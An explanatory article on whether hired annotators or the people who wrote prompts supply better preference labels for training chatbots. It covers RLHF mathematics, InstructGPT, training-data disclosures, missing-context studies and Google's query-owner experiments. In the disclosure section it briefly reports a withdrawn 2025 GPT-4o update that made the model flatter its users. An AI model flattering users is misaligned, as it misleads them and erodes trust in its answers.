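# Hired annotators or the person who asked: who should supply preference labels for language models

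## How do preference labels shape a language model, and who gives them?

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge found better. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these labels in large numbers and train on them late in development. By then the model has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. That makes it fluent, but it also tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including mistakes and abuse. Training on labels moves it toward answers that people judge helpful, accurate or safe. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

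Preference labels can come from several kinds of judge. The requester is the person who wrote the prompt for their own purposes and will use the answer. A hired annotator is paid to judge answers, usually to prompts that someone else wrote. "Outsider" means any judge other than the requester, including hired annotators, experts and AI models. The developer's choice among these judges affects whose idea of a good answer shapes the chatbot.

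### From a prompt to a trained model

The process has four steps.

1. The developer takes a prompt, for example a request for a polite email that turns down an invitation.
2. The language model writes two answers, A and B. They differ because the model draws its words partly at random.
3. A judge reads both and records which is better. This record is the preference label.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of labels until it can give any answer a numerical score. Those scores then steer the training of the language model itself.

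Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, points out that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. A comparison contains no score, however, and the reward model has to produce one. Almost everyone bridges the gap with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, the chance that a judge prefers A is

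$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function, which turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and e⁻¹ is about 0.37, so the chance that the judge picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

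Training applies the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to fit the labels. The scores start out nearly arbitrary, and each label shifts them in favour of the answer the judge chose. The shift is proportional to the probability that the scores had given to the other outcome, so a surprising label leads to a larger shift. In the example, that probability is 0.27 for a label for A and 0.73 for a label for B.

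A standard reward model takes only the prompt and an answer as input, so it has no information about who made the label or what that person needed. Suppose a hundred people send the same prompt, and seventy prefer answer A while thirty, for good reasons, prefer answer B. The model fits these labels best when it scores A about 0.85 higher than B, which corresponds to a 70% chance that A is preferred, and A then outscores B for all hundred people. Labels from hired annotators enter the calculation in the same form, so replacing them with requesters' labels for the same answers changes the result only if the requesters choose differently. Lambert adds that the single score also reflects tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

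In the last stage the language model answers a further set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers without any human judge. Training favours high scores but penalises large departures from the starting model. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

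Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but computes an answer's score differently. It divides the probability that the model in training gives the answer by the probability that a frozen reference model gives it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant.

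### Who writes the prompt and who judges

Every label needs a prompt writer and a judge of the answers, and developers have filled these roles in several ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which paired customers' prompts with contractors' judgments. Anthropic built its first assistant data that year from the work of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by visitors' votes. UltraFeedback, an open dataset from 2023, relies on an LLM judge, a language model that a developer asks to compare or rate answers.

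| Who wrote the prompt | Who judged the answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A real user | A contractor | InstructGPT: about 40 contractors ranked answers to customers' prompts |
| A contractor | The same contractor | Anthropic's 2022 assistant data: crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between its replies |
| A real user | That user | Chatbot Arena: visitors type a prompt and vote between two models' answers |
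| A real user | An LLM judge | UltraFeedback: GPT-4 rated the answers; only part of the prompts came from real users' chats |

Contractors who judge answers to their own prompts are hard to classify as either hired annotators or people who asked. They know what they meant, which another contractor can only infer, but they wrote the prompt as part of a job and have no use for the answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that Anthropic selected crowdworkers in this role mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, did not filter them by how often they agreed, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

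Chatbot Arena's labels come closest to the requester's own judgment, though a visitor who types in a riddle to test the models, like a hired annotator, is not going to use the answer. OpenAI collects the same kind of label when ChatGPT shows a user two answers side by side.

An LLM judge, like a contractor labeling a stranger's prompt, has only the text to go on. Coyne notes that AI rankings cost far less than human ones, and that in early studies models trained on them did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on human rankings, or better. Benchmarks don't measure whether the person who asked got what they needed, so these results don't show how well an AI ranking can stand in for that person's own.

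### InstructGPT, the historical model

OpenAI built InstructGPT to make GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, follow instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers who tried early versions on the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. Contractors wrote the rest, because the project needed instruction-like prompts before customers had sent many. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model's training set contained 26,584 customer prompts and 6,623 contractor prompts, so about four in five came from customers.

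The judges were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. This made labelling much faster, because a ranking of four answers yields six pairs for the Bradley-Terry formula and a ranking of nine yields 36. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

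OpenAI asked the contractors to infer the intent behind each customer's prompt as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts" and that the two groups might understand the same prompt differently.

The instructions also shaped the labels. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor comparing the same two answers could reasonably have chosen differently under each set of instructions.

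The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data ranked the models similarly. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by contractors in the fifth group and 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

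All of these figures compare hired annotators with other hired annotators. They are good evidence that the reward model had learned something contractors share, beyond the quirks of a few individuals, but they cannot show that customers would have made the same choices, because no customer in the evaluation judged an answer to their own prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values in any broader sense. Contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the labels. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so their preferences also shaped the labels. Customers had an indirect influence through the prompts used to train the model. For most of the project, OpenAI selected these customers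 from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

Coyne reads the arrangement as what he calls extension, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle themselves. The screening test fits this reading, since it selected for agreement with the researchers. On this view, contractors can be removed from the customer as long as they judge as OpenAI would. That distance becomes a problem if the goal is to find out what the customer wanted. OpenAI had stated this goal too, since the paper says it aims to train models that act in accordance with the user's intention.

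### What developers disclose today

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The summary is meant to increase transparency and help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The template therefore covers where the content came from, but it has no question about who judged the model's answers.

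OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers every possible source of preference labels but does not mention the labels themselves. OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to their settings and opt-outs. It used synthetic data from its earlier models, including GPT-5.6. OpenAI and its vendors also created data for the model, some of it with experienced professionals who produced examples of real office work. A reader cannot tell whether any of this material consists of comparisons between answers.

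Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its description of the training text. Chats and coding sessions may also enter training when users send feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allow the use of their data. Other training data may come from employees' use of internal model versions, and some is synthetic data from language models. The summary has no entry for hired annotators.

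Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing and safety, has a section headed "Crowd workers". According to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, Anthropic explains in the card that it engages people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section with this name. Anthropic's models thus draw on hired annotators for preference labels, and on users and AI models for at least some other training data. It is unclear to what extent users and AI models also supply preference labels.

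Neither company gives proportions in its summary or explains what happens when a user's vote conflicts with an annotator's ranking, or whether thumbs ratings reach the reward model. Other developers don't seem much more forthcoming. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 80 of these summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* assessment reports vague and incomplete information. The group's *Claude Opus 5* evaluation gave Anthropic's summary a C and a D+.

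Companies disclose little about their preference data, partly for commercial reasons. Lambert calls collecting and processing this data the most opaque part of post-training. He estimates that a typical order, delivered in several batches, costs about $500,000, and vendors' contracts often restrict the buyer from releasing the data. Laboratories also normally keep their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later removed them. Very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how it was collected; Lambert's best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. OpenAI was unusually specific after it withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. It disclosed that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal.

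## What does the requester know that a hired annotator does not?

A hired annotator sees a stranger's prompt and the answers to it. The requester also knows the situation that led to the prompt. Context is anything that affects the quality of an answer but is missing from the prompt, including the requester's goals, background and constraints, and the earlier conversation.

### One prompt, four kinds of missing context

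Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I remove duplicate rows from my spreadsheet?" and receives two answers. Answer A explains how to select the table, open the Data menu, choose the command that removes duplicates and tick the columns to compare, with a sentence on what each step does. Answer B is a single formula that writes a list of the unique rows beside the original table. Both are correct, and the prompt alone gives little reason to prefer either.

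The better answer depends on the requester's background and goal. A person who has never typed a formula needs A, while an analyst who writes formulas every day wants B and would find A tedious. Someone permanently cleaning a mailing list should use the command in A, because it deletes the extra rows. Someone who only wants to count how many different customers placed orders is better off with B, which leaves the order records intact.

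Constraints can rule out one of the answers. If the requester's employer requires staff to keep the original rows, following A would break that rule. If the office runs an old version of the program that lacks the function in the formula, B doesn't work. Earlier messages can also rule out an answer. If the requester wrote two messages earlier that the menu command is unavailable on their computer, an annotator who reads only the last message could easily choose A.

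These gaps don't all have the same effect. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on instructions with missing or ambiguous parts. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73. The agents were doing the work, not judging it, but the result suggests a problem for judges as well. An outsider can easily notice an unfinished task, but will see nothing wrong with finished work that breaks a rule they don't know.

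Knowing a user's background can change how safe a judge rates an answer. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers to questions about health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a specific person whose profile a health or finance professional had written. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") without a profile scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable people and 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable. The researchers did not check the LLM judge against human raters, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. They also added up to five personal details to the prompts, either those users said they would mention or those professionals considered most relevant, but this did not fully close the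 gap between the two ratings.

A person's usual preferences don't apply on every occasion. The requester knows whether they apply to the current request, but even a good profile leaves this out. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users, combines each preference and request with two situations, one where the chatbot should follow the preference and one where it should set it aside.

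Conversation history is the easiest kind of context to record, and leaving it out can change a chatbot's answer. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared chatbots' answers after a full conversation with their answers to the last message alone, and 45% differed materially (95% confidence interval 34% to 56%). *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) analyzed 1,389 conversations from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models. In about 44% of the conversations, part of the request appeared only in earlier messages, though some of those details may no longer have applied by the end.

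In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) hired crowdworkers to rate a system's replies in 40 conversations about film recommendations, and showed them none, part or all of the preceding conversation. Workers who saw no history rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no grounds to object. Agreement between workers on relevance rose from 0.53 with no history to 0.70 with all of it, measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on usefulness, however, fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Usefulness depends on whether the person asking would like the film, and the crowdworkers still disagreed about that after reading the whole conversation.

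### How often prompts leave context out

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined 3,580 prompts from five collections used to compare language models, including Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o, which could give a prompt more than one label, classed 76% as open to several detailed answers, 19% as matters of opinion and 18% as missing essential information. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts, about half, needed more context.

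The researchers used language models to generate plausible context for these prompts, in the form of follow-up questions with answers. One prompt was "Is coffee good for you?", and a follow-up question asked whether the person had hypertension. An answer that praises coffee for its antioxidants and its effect on alertness may suit most people but not someone with hypertension. The researchers then collected 2,700 human ratings on 100 prompts for each of three pairs of models, with three raters per comparison.

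When raters saw the added context, their agreement on the same answers rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Agreement among LLM judges rose by 8 to 11 points, and all of those gains were significant. Both groups also gave style, length or other surface features as reasons less often.

Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can reverse which of two models wins, but their human ratings support this only in part. Without context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. With context, they preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%, but the models had also seen the context and written new answers. When only the raters saw the context and the answers stayed the same, the model people preferred overall did not change for any of the three pairs. With LLM judges, the winner reversed for two pairs and a near tie became a clear win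 for the third. Individual human labels may still have changed, since shifts toward each model can cancel out in the overall win rate. The context was also invented, so the experiment cannot show what the people who wrote the prompts would have chosen.

Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer prompts without any context, then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how well the answers would suit different people. Gemini rated them as better suited to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts.

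### Why more raters remove noise but not missing context

A label can be wrong because the judge picked an answer by mistake or because the judge misjudged what the requester wanted. Suppose 60% of the people who send the spreadsheet prompt are novices who want the explained answer, A, and 40% are experts who want the short one, B. Every judge picks the answer they did not intend 15% of the time. Outsiders can't tell whether a novice or an expert sent the prompt, and all of them assume a novice.

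The requester's own label is then right for that requester 85% of the time. An outsider's label is also right 85% of the time if a novice sent the prompt. If an expert sent it, the outsider is right only by mistake, which happens 15% of the time. Overall, an outsider is right 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57% of the time.

If three outsiders vote, at least two of them choose A in 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 94% of cases. This helps novices but hurts experts, so the overall figure rises only to 59%.

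| Who supplies the label | Right if a novice asked | Right if an expert asked | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| One outsider | 85% | 15% | 57% |
| Majority of three outsiders | 94% | 6% | 59% |
| Majority of a very large number of outsiders | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 60% |

Slips differ from judge to judge, so they cancel out as the number of judges grows. Missing context pushes every outsider in the same direction, so adding judges only makes the shared mistake more consistent. The ceiling of 60% would remain even if some outsiders assumed the requester was an expert. Their labels don't depend on who asked, so any rule for combining them has to give novices and experts the same answer, and the best such rule gives the answer that suits whichever group is more common.

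Pooling does help when the requester is a novice, because the combined labels of three outsiders are then more reliable than the requester's single label. In this example, a large group of outsiders would be more reliable than the requester overall if more than 85% of requesters were novices. A question about the capital of France is an extreme case, because almost everyone who asks it wants the same thing. The argument for asking the requester is strongest when people who send the same words need different answers.

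Political theorists have studied the same limit in juries. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that a majority verdict becomes almost certain to be correct as the jury grows, provided the jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that when jurors share one body of evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For outsiders the evidence is the prompt, and under their assumption it misleads them whenever an expert wrote it. *Jury theorems*, a later chapter on this literature, concludes that even huge groups are fallible in almost all real applications.

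*Odds Law* (2026) includes a formula for how much the extra judges are worth. If the correctness of any two judges' votes has correlation γ, then n judges are worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/γ. In the spreadsheet example the correlation is 0.48, so even a thousand outsiders count for only about two independent judges.

### What disagreement among annotators can reveal

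Developers often use agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, but agreement doesn't show whether the annotators lack context. Two outsiders in the example agree 75% of the time, close to the 73% that OpenAI measured among InstructGPT's contractors. Two requesters who sent the same prompt agree only 51% of the time, because some requesters are novices and others are experts. A developer who chose judges by how often they agree would pick the outsiders, although the requesters' labels are right far more often.

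Annotators don't all make the same assumption, and their disagreements give some idea of what prompts leave open. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators per pair, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

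They then read small random samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair. Disagreement about length was the most common, present in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Underspecified prompts, which allowed more than one valid reading, were a cause in 20% and 22%. In 10% of each sample, the answers assumed different levels of expertise, as in the novice and expert case. Errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%, since annotators may miss a mistake or weigh it differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect differing preferences and that developers are wrong to treat them as simple noise.

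Annotators' votes don't show what the requesters wanted. An annotator who likes short answers will vote for them whether or not the requester likes them. Some votes may reflect no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates real preferences from "non-attitudes", where an annotator has no view but chooses because the task requires a choice. A typical sign is that the same annotator chooses differently when asked again.

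Asking the same person again also helps to explain why labels disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous labels from a forced choice reveal only how far the group leans toward one answer. An even split could come from people who each choose at random, from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from people who would have preferred to abstain. If two people disagree with each other more often than one person contradicts their own earlier labels, the gap reflects a lasting difference between people. Letting judges abstain shows how many have no preference.

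In the spreadsheet example, two requesters disagree 49% of the time, while one requester asked twice gives different answers 26% of the time. The gap shows that requesters fall into groups with different needs. For outsiders, both rates are 26%, so repeated labels from them would not reveal that 40% of requesters want something else. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

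*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that filters out annotators' errors while keeping real disagreement between groups of annotators. Like repeated labels, it can recover only differences that exist among the people who did the labelling.

### What training does with the labels

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on labels for the spreadsheet prompt, and the model sees only the prompt and the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the labels, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one answer's share of the labels to the other's. Outsiders choose A 85% of the time, which gives a gap of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. Requesters choose A 57% of the time (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), which gives a gap of ln(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28.

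Answer A wins either way, and only the strength of the preference differs. How much that matters depends on how hard the developer trains. In theory, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

$$p_0 \times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving the answer, r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 85% of the time with outsiders' labels and 57% with requesters' labels. If β is 0.1, the figures are almost 100% and 94%, so experts will rarely get the short answer even though the labels came from people like them.

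Requesters' labels change the winner in two situations. The first is when outsiders are wrong about who most requesters are. If experts made up 60% of requesters and outsiders still assumed a novice, the outsiders' gap would stay at 1.73 in favour of A, while the requesters' gap would become 0.28 in favour of B. The second is when the developer includes context in the model's input, such as the requester's level of experience. Requesters' labels then produce a gap of 1.73 for A among novices and 1.73 for B among experts, so each group gets the answer it wants. The same context would not help a model trained on the outsiders' labels, because the outsiders chose A regardless of who was asking.

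Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, developed a general theory of this problem. They define hidden context as any information that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. This includes the requester's situation, the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator followed. They proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. With only two answers, this is majority rule.

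The main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues uses feedback from requesters. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences, and most of the customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of students lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 units per student, yet four in five students prefer an answer that leaves it out. A comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it receives.

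Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to direct preference optimization. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Training favours the medium summary, even though it has the lowest average value of the three. In another, which answer wins depends on whether a third answer makes up 2% or 4% of the sampled answers. The researchers also found that developers can approximately correct the training if they know which pairs of labels came from the same user. Developers would have to keep that link, which anonymous labels lack.

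A developer can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number, and tested them on data Anthropic collected in 2022 from crowdworkers, who judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the conversation and answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels. It explained 53% for the two sets combined, where the model had no information about which instruction the annotator had followed. A low figure suggests that information is missing but doesn't identify it.

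Standard reward models do not reliably indicate when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the difference between the scores a model gives two responses could distinguish pairs that divided annotators from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while the researchers' own models, which predict a range of scores, reached about 0.6.

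A chatbot could also ask the requester for the missing information, but LLM judges tend to score such replies lower. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge rate replies to underspecified prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, and replies that asked a clarifying question averaged 6.9.

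## What did search engine evaluation find when searchers were compared with hired assessors?

Search companies had to choose between requesters and outsiders long before chatbots existed. To learn whether a change improves a search engine, a company usually samples queries from its logs, collects results from the old and new versions, and pays relevance assessors to judge them. The query owner, who typed the query for their own purpose, normally takes no part. Academic researchers do something similar with test collections, which combine a fixed set of documents, a list of search topics, and assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The best-known collections come from TREC, a series of evaluation workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No one can read every document, so the organisers pool the top results from all the competing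 systems and the assessors judge only those. Systems score higher when relevant documents appear near the top of their lists.

### Google's test with query owners

*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) measured what evaluation loses when hired assessors judge other people's queries. Chouldechova worked at Stanford University and Mease at Google. A company can't trace the people behind logged queries and ask for their opinion, so the researchers asked assessors for their own queries. On seven occasions over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their Google search history and contribute one query they had issued for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries with known owners.

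Over the next seven weeks the researchers ran six experiments on subsets of these queries. Assessors saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had issued the query, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other people drawn at random from the same pool. The screen didn't show whose query it was, so owners could recognise their own queries only from memory. The researchers randomised which set appeared on the left.

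Owners and non-owners therefore did the same job for the same employer, so most differences in pay, training or skill should even out. Because the owners were paid too, the experiments compare people who had asked the question with people who had not, rather than volunteers with paid workers.

To score the choices, the researchers needed pairs in which one set was better. They built these from Google's ranking, on the principle that it is better on average than any rearrangement of it. The table shows the five experiments of this kind. The last two columns give the smallest number of assessors, each judging one query, needed to show a statistically significant preference for the better set.

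| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten, with two results from ranks 2–5 swapped with two from ranks 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The top ten, with the 11th and 12th results inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 |
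| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same, with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

The first four experiments used the same 5,000 queries, and the fifth used the 4,870 queries that had at least five words. In the fifth, for example, the worse version of "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" left out "Mastercard".

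Choosing the better set scored +1, choosing the worse set −1 and stating no preference 0. Owners scored higher on average than non-owners in all five experiments, by between 0.003 and 0.049 points, but the gap was statistically significant only in Experiments 1, 2 and 5. In Experiment 1 the gain came from owners saying "no preference" less often, as they made about as many wrong choices as non-owners. In Experiment 5 it came from owners making fewer wrong choices.

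These scores are an imperfect measure of accuracy. The better set was better only on average, so an owner with a good reason to prefer the other set lost a point for it. Owners had also already seen Google's results for their queries and may have recognised them. Chouldechova and Mease designed Experiment 1 to prevent this by making both sets differ from Google's usual page in nine of the ten positions. In Experiments 2 and 5 the better set was Google's own top ten, so memory could explain part of the owners' advantage. But the better set was also Google's top ten in Experiment 3, where owners had almost no advantage, which suggests that recognition did not have a strong effect.

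Many assessors also didn't finish their tasks. The researchers could use a query only if its owner and at least one other person had judged it, which left 39% to 55% of the queries, depending on the experiment.

### Why a slightly higher score needs far fewer judgments

In Experiment 5, owners reached the same conclusion with 44% fewer assessors, although the gap was only 0.049 on a scale from −1 to +1. The reduction was this large because the number of judgments needed depends on the square of the average score.

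Suppose n assessors give an average score m, and their individual scores have standard deviation s. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is

$$m \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The assessors have shown that the change is an improvement when the whole interval lies above zero. This requires m to be greater than 1.96s/√n, and solving for n gives

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

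If the spread of scores stays the same, doubling the average score therefore cuts the required number of assessors to a quarter. If non-owners' scores average m and owners' average m + Δ, a study needs only (m/(m+Δ))² times as many owners as non-owners. An average 30% higher gives 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59, or 41% fewer assessors, which is what the researchers found in Experiment 2.

Using owners instead of non-owners reduces the required sample most when the two versions of a search engine hardly differ. Chouldechova and Mease give an example in which 1.96s is set to 1. If non-owners average 0.03 and owners 0.07, the required samples are about 1,111 and 204. If non-owners average 0.30 and owners 0.34, they are about 11 and 9. The same 0.04 difference more than doubles the first score but adds only 13% to the second. A mature search engine improves mostly through small changes, which take the most judgments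 to test.

The numbers in the table are minimums. A new test of that size would reach significance only about half the time, because a sample's average falls below the true average as often as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many assessors, whether they are owners or non-owners, so the percentage saved stays the same.

The table also implies that one owner was worth about 1.7 non-owners in Experiment 2, about 1.8 in Experiment 5, and one in Experiment 3. If a company only wanted to detect the improvement and could hire non-owners at half the price, it would have done better to hire more of them. This assumes that non-owners lean the same way as owners, but less strongly.

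### Experiment 6 and the limits of the method

The sixth experiment suggests that this assumption can fail. It compared two real versions of Google's search algorithm on the 4,420 queries that the change affected, and nobody knew in advance which version was better. Earlier assessors had rated the change fairly negatively, while measurements of user behavior in live traffic had been much closer to neutral. The researchers were curious about this discrepancy because Google's evaluation methods had usually agreed.

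Non-owners again rated the change negatively. Owners rated it close to neutral, matching the live traffic results, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. If the live traffic results were accurate, hiring more non-owners would only have made Google more confident in a wrong conclusion.

The evidence is thin. Chouldechova and Mease could not describe the two algorithms or publish the traffic data, and they admitted that this kept them from making their argument convincing to readers. They also report a single case, which interested them because assessors and live traffic already disagreed, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

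They name several practical obstacles to using owners more widely:

- A company has to recruit people who are willing to judge and then ask them for queries, and the researchers didn't claim to have found a good way of doing this.
- Owners drop out of long studies and leave queries that no one else can judge as an owner, so the set shrinks or the company has to keep finding replacements.
- The contributed queries are not typical. Their rate of spelling errors was about half that of a random sample from Google's US logs, perhaps because people who mistype a query usually correct it at once and then pick the corrected version from their history.

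The researchers had also discouraged assessors from contributing highly personal or confidential queries, since other people in the pool would see them. This probably removed many searches about health, money and relationships, where an outsider is likely to know least about the searcher's situation.

Chouldechova and Mease nevertheless expected query owners to become necessary as judges. Search engines were starting to adapt results to a user's location, history and social connections, and a stranger has little basis for judging results chosen for someone else. Their experiments used results that were not personalised, so they thought the gap would be larger in practice. Chatbot developers can recruit judges the same way, by paying people to judge answers to prompts from their own lives.

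### Why Voorhees found that the choice of assessor hardly mattered

Search researchers had known for decades that assessors disagree, and many had concluded that this made little difference. The standard evidence comes from *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), a study she did at NIST to check whether TREC's collections were reliable.

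In the fourth TREC workshop, the assessor who wrote a topic also judged the documents for it. Voorhees had two more assessors independently judge a sample of those documents, including up to 200 that the topic's author had marked relevant and up to 200 marked irrelevant. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part in all. Voorhees then ranked the competing search systems using different combinations of the three sets of judgments on 48 topics.

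The assessors often disagreed about individual documents. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalyses Voorhees's data, reports overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 between the topic's author and the two other assessors. Overlap is the number of documents that both people call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Each pair therefore disagreed on more than half of the documents that either considered relevant. Voorhees's sample contained most of the documents that the topic's author had marked relevant but few of the others, which made agreement look higher than it was. The reanalysis estimates overlaps of only 0.30 and 0.35 for all the pooled documents.

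The system rankings, however, barely changed. Voorhees compared them using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Her average was 0.938, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. In that workshop, 33 systems searched the full collection, so about 16 of their 528 pairs would switch.

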